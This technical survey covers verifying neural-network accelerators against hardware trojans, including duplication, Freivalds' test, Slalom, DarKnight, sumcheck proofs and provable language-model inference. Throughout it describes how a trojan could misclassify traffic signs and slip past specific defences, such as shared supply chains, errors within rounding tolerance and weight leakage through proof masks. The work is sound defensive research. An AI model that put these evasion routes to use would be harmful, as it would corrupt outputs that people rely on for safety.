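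Shuffling the inputs doesn't change the network's answer if the weights are shuffled the same way, because a neuron computes a sum such as x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the total. If a trojan monitors the first input for the value 255, the intended pixel would then be there only by chance. Rearranging the bits within a number is harder to handle, because an ordinary multiplier needs them in their proper order, so a circuit has to restore that order first.

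A Southampton thesis, *Robust and hardware efficient hardware accelerator design for convolutional neural networks*, reports a defence with an overhead below 0.1%. With it in place, trojans that respond to a certain position, value, pattern or sequence activated less than 2% of the time. The defence needed at most 45 images to detect trojans attached to particular neurons. It also reduced the success rate of backdoors trained into the model to below 5% for patches in a fixed place, and to below 30% for patches in random places and for triggers that warp the whole image.

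These results apply to the trojans tested. An attacker who knows about the defence could use a trigger that shuffling doesn't affect, such as the picture counter in the *FINN-Tro* trojan. If the same foundry makes the circuit that restores the order, it could place a trojan behind that circuit. Rearranging the bits of a weight also doesn't change how many of them are 1. A trojan might therefore still recognise a known model by counting the 1s, and the defence would then fail the guessing game that defines function secrecy.

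### Computing on ciphertexts

Homomorphic encryption lets the chip compute on data without decrypting it. Adding an encrypted 7 to an encrypted 4 gives an encrypted 11, and multiplying them gives an encrypted 28. The secret key would stay in the trusted part of the car, which would encrypt the picture, send it to the accelerator and decrypt the scores that come back.

Cheerla and colleagues used CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic with real numbers. CKKS can add and multiply, but it cannot directly compute a function like ReLU, so they replaced ReLU with x². The size of the ciphertext limits how many multiplications can be done in a row. Their settings allowed five, which was enough for their two-layer network. A deeper network needs larger ciphertexts or a computationally intensive step that makes further multiplications possible.

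In the 2025 test, a single classification took about five seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 70 metres in that time, and the sign classifier is far larger than the test network. Some of the delay was avoidable, since each ciphertext had room for 8,192 numbers and the input filled only three. Packing in more data would get more done in the same time, but would not by itself speed up a single small calculation.

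How well homomorphic encryption protects against a trojan depends on what the owner encrypts. Cheerla and colleagues encrypted only the input. This would not stop the traffic-sign trojan, which could replace the same 30 weights without reading the picture.

The owner can encrypt the weights too, which makes each multiplication require more computation. The chip then cannot read the weights or confirm which model it is running, but it still follows a visible sequence of operations that reveals the number and size of the layers. Hiding this sequence would require a universal circuit, as with garbling, and would multiply the amount of computation again.

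The chip can still change numbers it cannot read. Homomorphic encryption has to allow arithmetic on ciphertexts, so the chip can add 5 to the encrypted score for "right of way", just as it could with a masked score. It can do the same to an encrypted weight if the attacker has guessed where that weight is stored. The result therefore needs a separate check.

### Who is kept from the model

The table includes garbled circuits for comparison. The slowdowns for garbled circuits and homomorphic encryption come from the same two-layer network and can't be used to predict the slowdowns for larger networks.

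| Method | Hidden from whom | What leaks | Cost | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption | Host, memory and anyone tapping the wires | Architecture to outsiders; the whole model to the chip | 0.2–3.1% slower on an FPGA, without integrity checks | Strong if the chip and its maker are honest; none against a trojan in the chip |
| Logic locking | Foundry, which does not learn the full circuit | Weights loaded later; every signal once the chip has its key | Up to 12% more area for common locks; 1.6–106% with a small cipher | Attackers have broken many locks within hours |
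| Shuffle and substitution | Trojans that look for fixed values or places | Picture counts; the true order wherever the chip restores it | Below 0.1% | Tests against particular trojans, no proof |
| Homomorphic encryption of the picture | The chip, which cannot read the picture | Weights and architecture | Over 20,000 times slower | Mathematical proof of secrecy for the picture; no integrity |
| Homomorphic encryption of picture and weights | The chip, which cannot read either | Architecture | Higher still | Mathematical proof of secrecy for both; no integrity |
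| Garbled circuits | The chip | Wiring, unless the owner hides the function too | 161 times slower | Mathematical proof of secrecy; forged outputs fail if the decoding key stays off the chip |

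## Checking results by repetition and random tests

The most direct check on a chip is to run the same work on a second one. The car could carry two accelerators from different makers, run the sign classifier on both and accept an answer only if they agree. If one chip has a trojan that misclassifies a patched stop sign as "right of way" and the other is sound, the answers differ and the car rejects them. The car can't determine which chip is wrong from two answers, but with a third chip it could take a majority vote.

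Duplication fails if the chips share a trojan. Two makers may buy the same circuit block, use the same design software or send their layouts to the same foundry, and an attacker at any of these points can reach both products. Both chips then output "right of way", and the comparison passes. Buyers can rarely trace both supply chains far enough to rule this out, so duplication does not provide computational integrity in the strict sense, which must hold whatever the chips do. It does make the attack harder, because chips from different makers will usually arrange a model differently in memory, and a trojan that finds weights by their addresses would need separate preparation for each chip.

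### Copies inside one chip

Checking results on a second accelerator doubles the hardware. In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski of Southampton instead copied only the parts of a chip where a trojan does the most damage. To find those parts, they designed accelerators for three small image classifiers trained on German traffic signs, put a trojan into one processing unit at a time, and counted the misread signs.

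| Location of the trojan | Signs misread |
|---|---|
| No trojan | 4–9% |
| Convolution, normalisation or fully connected layer | 4–14% |
| Max pooling, in units that handle the centre of the picture | 16–35% |
| ReLU | 68–91% |
| The unit that picks the highest score | 100% |

One of the researchers' two defences builds three copies of each vulnerable unit and takes a majority vote, which corrects a wrong value immediately. This adds 6 to 10% to the chip's area. They put the increase at 99% if every unit is protected, which seems low for three copies of everything.

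The other defence adds only a few spare units. In each clock cycle, a controller picks one working unit, gives its input to two spares and compares the three results. If the working unit disagrees with the majority, a backup replaces it. The defence adds 0.2 to 0.4% to the area, but a full round of checks takes 52 to 148 clock cycles, and the chip may compute wrong values in the meantime. A trojan that corrupts a single comparison would probably escape detection, because the controller is unlikely to be checking that unit at that moment.

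In the main test, the attacker could alter one unit and chose the most damaging one. The unprotected chips misread every sign, those with voting misread 9 to 14%, and those with the rotating check misread 5 to 14%. But an attacker can defeat voting by altering two of three copies or the voting circuit itself. All the copies come from one design and one factory, so they may well share a trojan.

The choice of what to protect also depends on the trojan the researchers tested. In the convolution and fully connected layers, their trojan only made a multiplier less precise, so it did little harm. The traffic-sign trojan, by contrast, replaces weights in the last fully connected layer, so all three copies of the unit that picks the highest score would receive the same false scores and give the same result, "right of way".

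### Testing chips that cannot recognise a test

*Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) combines copies with testing in a way that allows a mathematical guarantee. A trojan that passes every test but misbehaves in use needs some way to distinguish testing from use. It can react to a special input or count runs until the tests are likely to be over, and the design counters both methods.

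A small trusted circuit blocks special inputs by splitting each input into random shares and giving each chip only one. Much like the masked scores described earlier, a single share looks random whether it comes from a test or a real picture, so a patch on a stop sign never reaches the chip in recognisable form. The tester defeats counters by running each chip a random number of times, between 1 and a maximum T, before using it.

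Suppose a trojan activates on its kth run, and the car uses the chip for n pictures after testing. The trojan escapes the tests and still does harm only if the number of tests falls between k − n and k − 1. That is at most n of the T possible values, so

Pr[the trojan passes the tests and then activates in use] ≤ n/T

With up to a million tests and 1,000 pictures, the chance that a copy fails is at most 1 in 1,000. If three copies vote and each gets its own random number of tests, the vote is wrong only if at least two fail, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. Even identical trojans don't help the attacker much, because their counters run out at different times.

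The drawback is the amount of testing. At 30 runs a second, processing 1,000 pictures takes 33 seconds, while a million tests take over nine hours. Using more copies reduces the testing needed. With nine copies and a maximum of 100 tests per picture, the chance that five copies fail is about 1 in 80 million. The chips also have to compute on shares and exchange messages for non-linear steps, which takes much more work than running the network directly. The argument holds only if the attacker has no other channel to the chips, such as a radio signal.

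### Freivalds' test

Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a matrix product without repeating it. Rusins Freivalds published the method in 1977. Suppose the chip receives two matrices A and B and returns C, which it claims is AB. The verifier draws a random list of numbers r and checks whether

Cr = A(Br)

The brackets matter because multiplying B by r first gives a single list, so the verifier never has to multiply two matrices. If C is correct, the two sides are always equal.

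For example, the product of A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but a trojan changes the last entry, so the chip returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. If the verifier uses only zeros and ones, it can choose from four lists r.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
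| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

The test misses the error whenever the second number in r is 0, which is half the time. After 20 independent tests, the chance of missing it every time is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

The same reasoning covers any error in a matrix of any size. Let D = C − AB be the matrix of errors. If C is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry d. Once all the other numbers in r are fixed, at most one value of the number that d multiplies makes the row's sum zero. If the verifier draws each number from a set S of |S| values, the test misses the error with probability at most 1/|S|, and k independent tests all miss it with probability at most 1/|S|ᵏ. A single test with numbers drawn from a million values is about as strong as 20 tests with zeros and ones.

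The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. The test takes 3n², with n² for each of Br, A(Br) and Cr. For n = 4,096, the product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the test about 50 million, or about 1,365 times fewer. Repeating the test 20 times still takes about 68 times fewer multiplications than computing the product.

The saving in time is smaller, because fast chips are better at multiplying large matrices than at multiplying a matrix by a list. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports measurements on three hardware platforms, with ten tests per product. The test's share of the running time falls in proportion to 1/n, so the test is worthwhile mainly for large matrices. On Nvidia's H100, running the ten tests as one batch made them six to seven times faster.

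Unlike duplication, the test works even if every accelerator has the same trojan. But the chip must not have access to r before it returns C. If it had access and r were (1, 0), it could change the second column of C without failing the test. The protected verifier in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore freezes the claimed product before drawing any random numbers.

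### Checking a network layer by layer

The car classifies one picture at a time, so a fully connected layer multiplies a matrix of weights W by a single list x. Here the plain test saves nothing, because multiplying W by a random list takes as much work as computing Wx. Tramèr and Boneh solve this in *Slalom* by using the fact that the weights don't change. The trusted processor draws a secret list s once and computes z = sW in advance. When the GPU returns y as the value of Wx, the processor checks whether

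s · y = z · x

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, this takes 2,048 multiplications instead of about a million. The trusted processor also no longer needs the weights during use, which for VGG16 reduces the data it needs from 550 to 36 megabytes.

This check stops the traffic-sign trojan. The trusted processor computed z from the original weights, so an answer computed with 30 replaced weights fails the check unless the replacements happen to leave the result unchanged.

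The trusted part of Slalom is an enclave, an isolated area inside an Intel processor. The enclave checks the linear layers and itself computes the non-linear steps, which make up only about 1.5% of the work in VGG16. The table shows Slalom's speedup over the enclave alone, measured in images processed per second.

| Network | With checks | With checks and masked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 times | 10.7 times |
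| MobileNet, standard version | 3.6 times | not given |
| MobileNet, simplified version | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6–14.4 times | 4.4–9.0 times |

MobileNet gains least because its designers had already reduced the arithmetic in each layer, which leaves less work to hand to the GPU. The ResNet figures with masks come from a preliminary version that did all the necessary operations but didn't construct the masks properly. An unprotected GPU would be at least 50 times faster than the enclave, so the protection still slows the system considerably.

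The enclave must also prepare the masks in advance. For each picture, it multiplies a fresh random list by the weights of every layer, which is as much work as running the linear layers itself. Masking therefore helps only if pictures arrive in bursts and the enclave can prepare in between, so a car that reads signs continuously would run out of masks.

Reusing s saves work but creates a secret that an attacker can try to learn. Tramèr and Boneh show that using the same s for n checks multiplies the chance of accepting a wrong result by at most n, but Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) object in *Maverick* that each acceptance or rejection reveals information about s to the GPU. A car that stops using the chip after one failed check reveals little about s. Side channels may be the larger risk, because anyone who extracts s from the enclave can forge results that pass.

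### Encoding several inputs together

*DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) masks inputs without preparing each mask in advance. (Hanieh Hashemi is not the Hashemi who worked on GuardianMPC.) An enclave takes K inputs and one list of random noise, mixes them in K + 1 different ways and sends each mixture to a different GPU. Each GPU multiplies its mixture by the weights. The enclave then solves the resulting equations for the K answers and discards the result for the noise.

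To detect errors, the enclave sends out one more mixture than it needs. Suppose the input is 7, the noise is 4 and the layer has a single weight, 3. The enclave sends 7 + 4 = 11, 7 + 2 × 4 = 15 and 7 + 3 × 4 = 19 to three GPUs, which return 33, 45 and 57. It can now find the answer in two ways:

- 2 × 33 − 45 = 21
- 3 × 45 − 2 × 57 = 21

If the second GPU returns 50 instead of 45, the two calculations give 16 and 36, so the enclave rejects the result. In the real system, the mixing numbers are random and secret, and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime.

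This redundancy has the same weakness as duplicate chips. If all three GPUs have a trojan that replaces the weight 3 with 5, they return 55, 75 and 95. Both calculations then give 35, so the enclave accepts a wrong answer that Slalom's check would catch. The traffic-sign trojan works this way. Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram claim to detect errors only if at least one GPU is honest, so identical chips with the same trojan fall outside their guarantee.

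DarKnight was on average 12.5 times faster than the enclave alone at running networks and 6.5 times faster at training them. Its clearest advantage is in training, since the weights change after every batch and Slalom's precomputed values would soon be out of date. With error detection, it ran VGG16 about 13 times faster than the enclave and 1.45 times faster than Slalom. Three unprotected GPUs were still 24 to 41 times faster than DarKnight at training. The enclave must be trustworthy, and the inputs stay private only if fewer GPUs than a chosen limit pool their data.

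DarKnight hides the inputs but, like Slalom, keeps the real weights on the GPUs, so a trojan can still find the weights it is designed to replace.

### Rounding differences

All these checks assume that an honest chip returns exactly the expected number, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee this. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged because the format has no room for the extra digit. Adding 1 twice therefore still gives 16,777,216, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding the resulting 2 gives 16,777,218. Chips add long sums in different orders, so two honest accelerators can return slightly different scores.

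For the car, this matters mostly when two scores are almost equal. Language models are more sensitive because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Sable* (2026) points out that results can change with the software routine, the batch size and the order of additions, and that one different token changes all the later ones. Anyone who reruns a long answer on another chip and compares the texts may find a mismatch even if nobody has cheated.

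One remedy is to use whole numbers, as Slalom does. It calculates modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, so every chip that works correctly gets the same result. The designer has to make sure no value exceeds the prime and wraps around.

The alternative is to accept small differences. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a version of Freivalds' test that passes if the two sides differ by less than a tolerance ε. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, set ε by measuring honest GPUs and draw the random numbers from a bell curve. A wrong result then passes one test with probability at most

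2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where σ is the size of the error in the worst row and Φ(v) is the chance that a standard bell-curve number falls below v. An error ten times the tolerance passes one test about 8% of the time, and five tests about 3 times in a million. An error equal to the tolerance passes a single test 68% of the time, and much smaller errors nearly always pass.

Language models tolerate small losses of precision, as Chen and colleagues argue, when the losses come from accidental rounding. An attacker, however, can choose the errors. If "stop" scores only slightly higher than "right of way", a change within the tolerance could reverse the decision, and small changes in many layers might add up. Whole-number arithmetic needs no such tolerance, so it is better suited to defending against backdoors.

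### Language models

Freivalds' test relies on the rule that A(Br) equals (AB)r, and functions such as ReLU do not follow any such rule. In image classifiers, the trusted processor can compute these functions itself. This becomes a burden in language models, where a step called attention compares each token with every earlier one. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, attention produces many tables of up to 36 million entries each, and the trusted processor would have to compute an exponential for every entry.

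Chen and colleagues have the GPU compute the exponentials and the trusted processor check them with logarithms. Suppose two entries are 1 and 2, so the GPU should return e¹ and e². The processor raises the returned numbers to secret powers, say 3 and 5, multiplies the results and takes the logarithm, which should be 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13. If the GPU had swapped the two values, the logarithm would be 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. The processor needs to compute only one logarithm per row instead of an exponential per entry.

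The VeriAttn system was tested on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. With 6,000-token prompts, it produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than with Slalom's division of the work. For 10,000-token answers, it generated each token 3.9 to 5.4 times faster than with Slalom's division and 2.2 to 3.2 times faster than without a GPU. Slalom's division was slower than using no GPU for long answers because moving data back and forth took so long. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation took roughly 100 times as long as VeriAttn. VeriAttn does not hide the input or the model.

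Maverick is meant for users who trust their own computer but not the server that runs a large public model. The user's computer tests only a few randomly chosen entries of each result, which by itself would probably miss an error in a single entry. An error-correcting code therefore turns the result into a longer list in which any error affects many entries. If an error affects at least a tenth of them, the chance that 200 random picks all miss it is below one in a billion. The check uses no secret list, and its data depends only on the public weights, so anyone can prepare the data once and everyone can verify it.

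Merbaum and colleagues tried this on a laptop without a separate graphics chip and on a desktop with a consumer GPU. On a model with 32 billion weights, these machines produced tokens 81 to 270 times faster than they could on their own. That comparison favours the method because the model didn't fit into either machine's memory, and the laptop alone needed almost an hour for 128 tokens. The absolute speeds are more informative. With Llama 4, which has 400 billion weights, the laptop produced 7 to 15 verified tokens a second and the desktop 24 to 33. Rounding to whole numbers changed the models' scores on a standard measure of text prediction by at most 0.2%.

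Maverick can also mask the user's input, but then every multiplication requires the two machines to exchange messages, so they must be close together. MOSAIC, a system from the same period, also hides the model from the untrusted GPUs, but according to Merbaum and colleagues it adds noise to the results and does not verify them.

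## Proofs that a chip computed correctly

Freivalds' test covers only matrix products, so the trusted processor in Slalom still computes every ReLU. A proof system lets the untrusted chip do the whole calculation. Along with each result, the chip produces evidence that every step was right, which the verifier can check with much less work than the calculation took.

### A fast chip and a slow chip

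Riad Wahby and others applied this idea to untrusted foundries in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), which introduced a system called Zebra. Buyers who need a trustworthy chip can order it from a foundry they trust, but that foundry may use much older technology. Wahby, Ji and colleagues say in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017) that the older technology can make the chip orders of magnitude worse in price and performance.

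Zebra uses two chips: a prover made by an advanced but untrusted foundry, and a verifier made by a trusted factory. A trusted integrator puts them together. The prover runs the calculation and proves each result. The verifier is slow, but it can keep up because checking a proof takes little work. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, lists hardware trojans in contract manufacturing among the reasons to use such proofs.

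The arrangement is worthwhile only if the two chips together cost less than one trusted chip that does the calculation directly. To compare them, Wahby and his co-authors use energy per run as a proxy for operating cost and the chip area needed for a given speed as a proxy for manufacturing cost.

### Sumcheck on four weights

Zebra relies on sumcheck, a protocol for checking a long sum without adding it up. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published it in 1992. Suppose a neuron has weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5. The chip returns 40 as the sum of the products. Two bits, a and b, number the four positions.

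| a | b | Weight | Input | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

The formula W(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b gives the four weights, and X(a, b) = 2 + 2a + b gives the four inputs. The protocol exposes errors by evaluating both formulas at points outside the table, such as a = 5. Every list of numbers has exactly one such formula in which no variable is raised to a power above 1. Mathematicians call it the list's multilinear extension.

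1. The chip adds up the products for b = 0 and b = 1 but leaves a open. It sends the result, g₁(a) = 8a² + 16a + 8. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 8 + 32 = 40.
2. The verifier draws a random number for a, say 5, and computes g₁(5) = 288. The two products for a = 5 should now add up to 288.
3. The chip sends the product for a = 5 with b left open, g₂(b) = b² + 23b + 132. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 132 + 156 = 288.
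4. The verifier draws 3 for b and computes g₂(3) = 210. It then works out W(5, 3) = 14 and X(5, 3) = 15 from the real weights and inputs. Since 14 × 15 = 210, it accepts.

Suppose a trojan makes the chip return 41. The correct g₁ would fail the first check, so the chip has to send a false one, such as 8a² + 17a + 8, which passes because 8 + 33 = 41. At a = 5, this polynomial gives 293 instead of 288. The chip therefore needs another false polynomial in the next round, such as b² + 28b + 132. At b = 3, this gives 225, but the verifier calculates 210 and rejects the result.

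The verifier misses the error only if it draws a number where the false and correct polynomials agree. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points. If the verifier draws each number at random from a set F of |F| values, the chance of missing the error is at most 2/|F| per round, or 4/|F| for both rounds. In practice, F is usually the set of whole numbers modulo a large prime. As with Freivalds' test, the chip must not have access to the random numbers in advance.

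Each round halves the number of values. Once a is 5, the four weights reduce to two, (1 − 5) × 1 + 5 × 3 = 11 and (1 − 5) × 2 + 5 × 4 = 12. Once b is 3, these reduce to one, (1 − 3) × 11 + 3 × 12 = 14. Because of this halving, all the rounds together take the chip only about twice as much computation as the first round, even for a sum of a million products, which takes 20 rounds.

### From the output back to the input

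In step 4, the verifier needs the real inputs, but a middle layer's inputs are themselves results from the untrusted chip. The protocol therefore turns a claim about each layer's output into a claim about the layer before it, until it reaches the picture and the weights. The verifier can get both from a trusted source.

To do this, the designers write the calculation as an arithmetic circuit, which consists of layers of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. They number the layers backwards, so layer 0 is the output and layer d is the input. If Vᵢ(h) is the value of gate h in layer i, then

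Vᵢ₋₁(g) = Σ [add(g, h, k) · (Vᵢ(h) + Vᵢ(k)) + mult(g, h, k) · Vᵢ(h) · Vᵢ(k)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates h and k in layer i. The function add(g, h, k) is 1 if gate g adds the values of h and k, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. Nearly all the terms are zero, so the sum only picks out the two inputs of gate g. But it has the form that sumcheck needs.

1. The verifier evaluates the multilinear extension of the returned outputs at a random point. If any output is wrong, this value is almost certainly wrong too.
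2. Sumcheck reduces the claim about this value to claims about two values in layer 1.
3. The chip sends a polynomial H(t) that should give the values of layer 1 along the line through those two points. The verifier draws a random t, which leaves a single claim. For example, if the two values are 14 and 20 and H(t) = 14 + 6t, drawing t = 3 leaves the claim that the value there is 32.
4. They repeat this for every layer. At the end, the verifier computes the last value from the real inputs and compares it with the chip's.

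A trojan can change a number in any layer, but the chip then has to support a false claim all the way back to the input. Wahby and colleagues give a bound for a circuit made of N identical copies, each with d layers of G gates. If |y| is the number of outputs, then

Pr[the verifier accepts a wrong result] < (⌈log₂|y|⌉ + 6d · log₂(GN)) / |F|

For a circuit with 20 layers of about a million gates each and a million outputs, the numerator of the bound is 2,420. With a 61-bit prime as the denominator, the chance that the check accepts a wrong output is at most about 1 in 10¹⁵. This bound holds however much computing power the chip has.

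With a 31-bit prime, the chance would be about 1 in 900,000, which may be too high for a safety check. *Sable* uses 31-bit numbers in its prover because they are fast to process, but draws the random numbers for sumcheck from a larger set of about 2¹²⁴ values to lower this chance.

### When two chips beat one

Zebra did better than a single trusted chip only when the trusted factory's technology was more than about a decade behind the untrusted foundry's. The calculation also had to suit an arithmetic circuit and take tens of thousands of operations. Under those conditions, Zebra did about two to three times better. One suitable calculation uses the cryptographic elliptic curve Curve25519 and consists largely of additions and multiplications.

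These figures leave out a large computation. Before each run, someone has to evaluate the add and mult formulas at the random points the verifier will use, which takes about as much work as running the circuit once. Zebra's design relied on a trusted party to do this elsewhere and deliver the results on hard drives every day. Wahby and colleagues later called this assumption "preposterous".

Giraffe includes the cost and spreads it over many copies of the same calculation. Its operating cost matches a trusted chip's at about 30 parallel copies, whatever their size. A car could reach that number by checking 30 pictures together, but the answer for the first picture would have to wait until the last picture arrived.

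Zebra's prover also has separate hardware for every gate, which limits the size of the circuit. Giraffe reuses its hardware and can handle calculations 500 times larger. With enough copies, its prover does about ten times the work of running the circuit, whereas general-purpose proof systems at the time typically did at least ten million times the work. Giraffe's results come from detailed simulations and models, not manufactured chips.

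Zebra also assumes that the prover can communicate only through the verifier. A trojan that read the verifier's random numbers in advance, for instance through a shared power supply, could prepare a false proof that passes. The hard drives would contain values tied to those numbers, so nobody could be allowed to read or alter the drives in transit. The system also needs a fail-safe, because a prover can always return nothing or a proof that fails.

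### Why ReLU is harder than multiplication

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) used the sumcheck protocol to check neural network computations. It represented the networks as arithmetic circuits, which can only add and multiply, so the networks had to square numbers instead of applying ReLU. *zkCNN* (2021) added proofs for ReLU and for max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers. For a version of VGG16 with 15 million weights instead of 138.4 million, it took 88.3 seconds to prove one result and 59.3 milliseconds to check the 341-kilobyte proof.

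ReLU takes a processor almost no time, but proving it takes a lot of computation because numbers modulo a prime have no sign. The system stores −3 as p − 3, which looks like any other large number. To show that a number is negative, the prover traditionally splits it into bits, proves that each bit is 0 or 1, and proves that the bits, weighted by powers of two, add up to the number.

Mystique, an earlier proof system, took about eight minutes to prove the non-linear functions in one run of ResNet-101, an image classifier. That was more than 80% of the total time (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*). Each exponential, division or inverse square root required 3,000 to 11,000 multiplications.

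Lookup arguments avoid most of this work. The prover and verifier agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs of a function, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. A table for 61-bit numbers would have about 2 × 10¹⁸ rows, so Hao and colleagues split each number into pieces of 5 to 12 bits, which need tables of 32 to 4,096 rows. Their proofs for common non-linear functions ran 50 to 179 times faster than Mystique's.

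A trojan can exploit the splitting of a number into pieces. Suppose the system calculates modulo 13 and uses the values from 7 to 12 for negative numbers. The number 2 is 0010 in binary, but 1111, or 15, also equals 2 modulo 13. Because 15 is large, a chip that used 1111 could make 2 appear negative, and ReLU would then give 0 instead of 2. Hao and colleagues prevent this with an additional proof that the pieces form a number below the prime, here 13.

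*Sable* uses a lookup argument called LogUp, which turns the question of whether a value is in the table into an equation between fractions. Suppose the table contains 10, 20 and 30, each standing for one input-output pair. The chip used 10 once and 30 twice, and it commits to those counts. The verifier then draws a random number, say 40, and the two sides should agree:

1/(40 − 10) + 1/(40 − 30) + 1/(40 − 30) = 1/(40 − 10) + 0/(40 − 20) + 2/(40 − 30)

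Both sides equal 7/30. If the chip had used 25, which is not in the table, the two sides would differ for almost every random number, whatever counts it had committed to. The prover uses sumcheck to prove these long sums of fractions.

The check would miss the invalid value 25 if the chip used it exactly p times, because those fractions would add up to p/(40 − 25), which is 0 modulo p. Large models need enough lookups for this to happen. Running 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, takes about 700 billion lookups, but *Sable*'s prime is only about two billion. *Sable* therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, or about a billion, and checks each group separately.

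### Tying the proof to the intended model

If a proof does not fix the weights, it shows only that some set of weights turns the picture into the answer. A trojan could substitute weights that output "right of way" for every picture and still produce a valid proof. The verifier therefore has to check that the chip used the intended weights.

In the sumcheck example, the verifier computed W(5, 3) = 14 from its own copy of the weights. This takes a pass over all the weights, which is too much work for a small verifier if the network is large. With a commitment, the verifier stores only a short fingerprint of the weights, which the model owner's trusted computer calculates once. During a proof, the chip supplies the value 14 and an opening, which is a short additional proof that the committed weights give 14 at (5, 3).

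Suppose the traffic-sign trojan replaces the weight 4 with 9. The formula becomes W(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b + 5ab, so W(5, 3) is 89. The chip cannot prove that the committed weights give 89, and if it supplies 14 instead, the last sumcheck equation almost certainly fails.

A commitment inside a proof connects the model's fingerprint to the numbers in the calculation, which an ordinary hash of the model file does not do. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two common kinds. One encodes the data, hashes it in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. The other computes a weighted sum of millions of points on an elliptic curve.

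Like any specification, the commitment has to come from a trusted machine, not the suspect accelerator. If the model is open, anyone can recompute the fingerprint that *Sable* uses and compare it.

### What zero knowledge hides, and from whom

A company may want to prove that it used a certain model without showing customers the weights. Ordinary sumcheck reveals too much for this. In the example, the verifier learns from g₁(0) = 8 that the first two products add up to 8, and enough values of this kind would reveal the weights.

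A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. The formal definition, like the one for garbling schemes, uses a simulator. The simulator has only the public information, such as the commitment, the input and the output, and must produce conversations that the verifier cannot distinguish from real ones. Designers usually make a proof zero-knowledge by masking the prover's messages with random numbers.

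*Sable* does not have this property. Its developer estimates that about 20,000 proofs of this kind would leak a closed model's weights, so he intends the current system for open models.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the verifier but not from the prover, which needs them to make the proof. Hao and colleagues define the weights as the prover's own secret input. The chip that makes the proof reads every weight and every intermediate value, so there is no function secrecy against that chip.

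The random masks may help a trojan leak the model. Instead of choosing a mask at random, the chip could use an encrypted piece of the weights, which looks just as random. The proof would still be valid, and an attacker who collected enough proofs could decrypt the pieces.

In the car, zero knowledge hides the model from the trusted verifier, but the untrusted accelerator still has access to it. Hiding the model from the verifier is useful if the car maker licenses a sign classifier from a firm that doesn't want the verifier to have the weights.

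### Proving times for language models

Most recent research on proofs for neural networks concerns hosted language models. A provider could secretly use a cheaper model, and users could not easily tell from the text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also mentions attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user. A proof that covers the whole calculation would also expose a hardware backdoor, because it would reveal a wrong output whatever the cause.

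The table converts published figures to seconds of proving per token. The FlashProve figure comes from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the *Sable* figure from its own paper, and the others from Xia and colleagues.

| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, an early language model | Server processor | about 0.68 |
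| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 0.39 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Server processors | 0.34–0.47 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | Server processor | about 0.30 |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 GPU | 0.019 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 GPU | about 0.009 |

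These systems prove different things on different hardware, so the table is a better guide to general progress than to how they rank. The Attestable figure comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed. FlashProve benefits from its model's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 17 billion of the model's weights for each token. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, is designed to hide the weights as well as prove the result, as FlashProve is.

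Proving is still much slower than running the model. A *Sable* proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. FlashProve's overhead per GPU was about 72 times, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. FlashProve also works on 24 requests at once. At 1,024 tokens per request and about 111 tokens a second across the batch, a batch takes nearly four minutes, so a single user would not get a proof in the nine seconds that this rate implies for one request.

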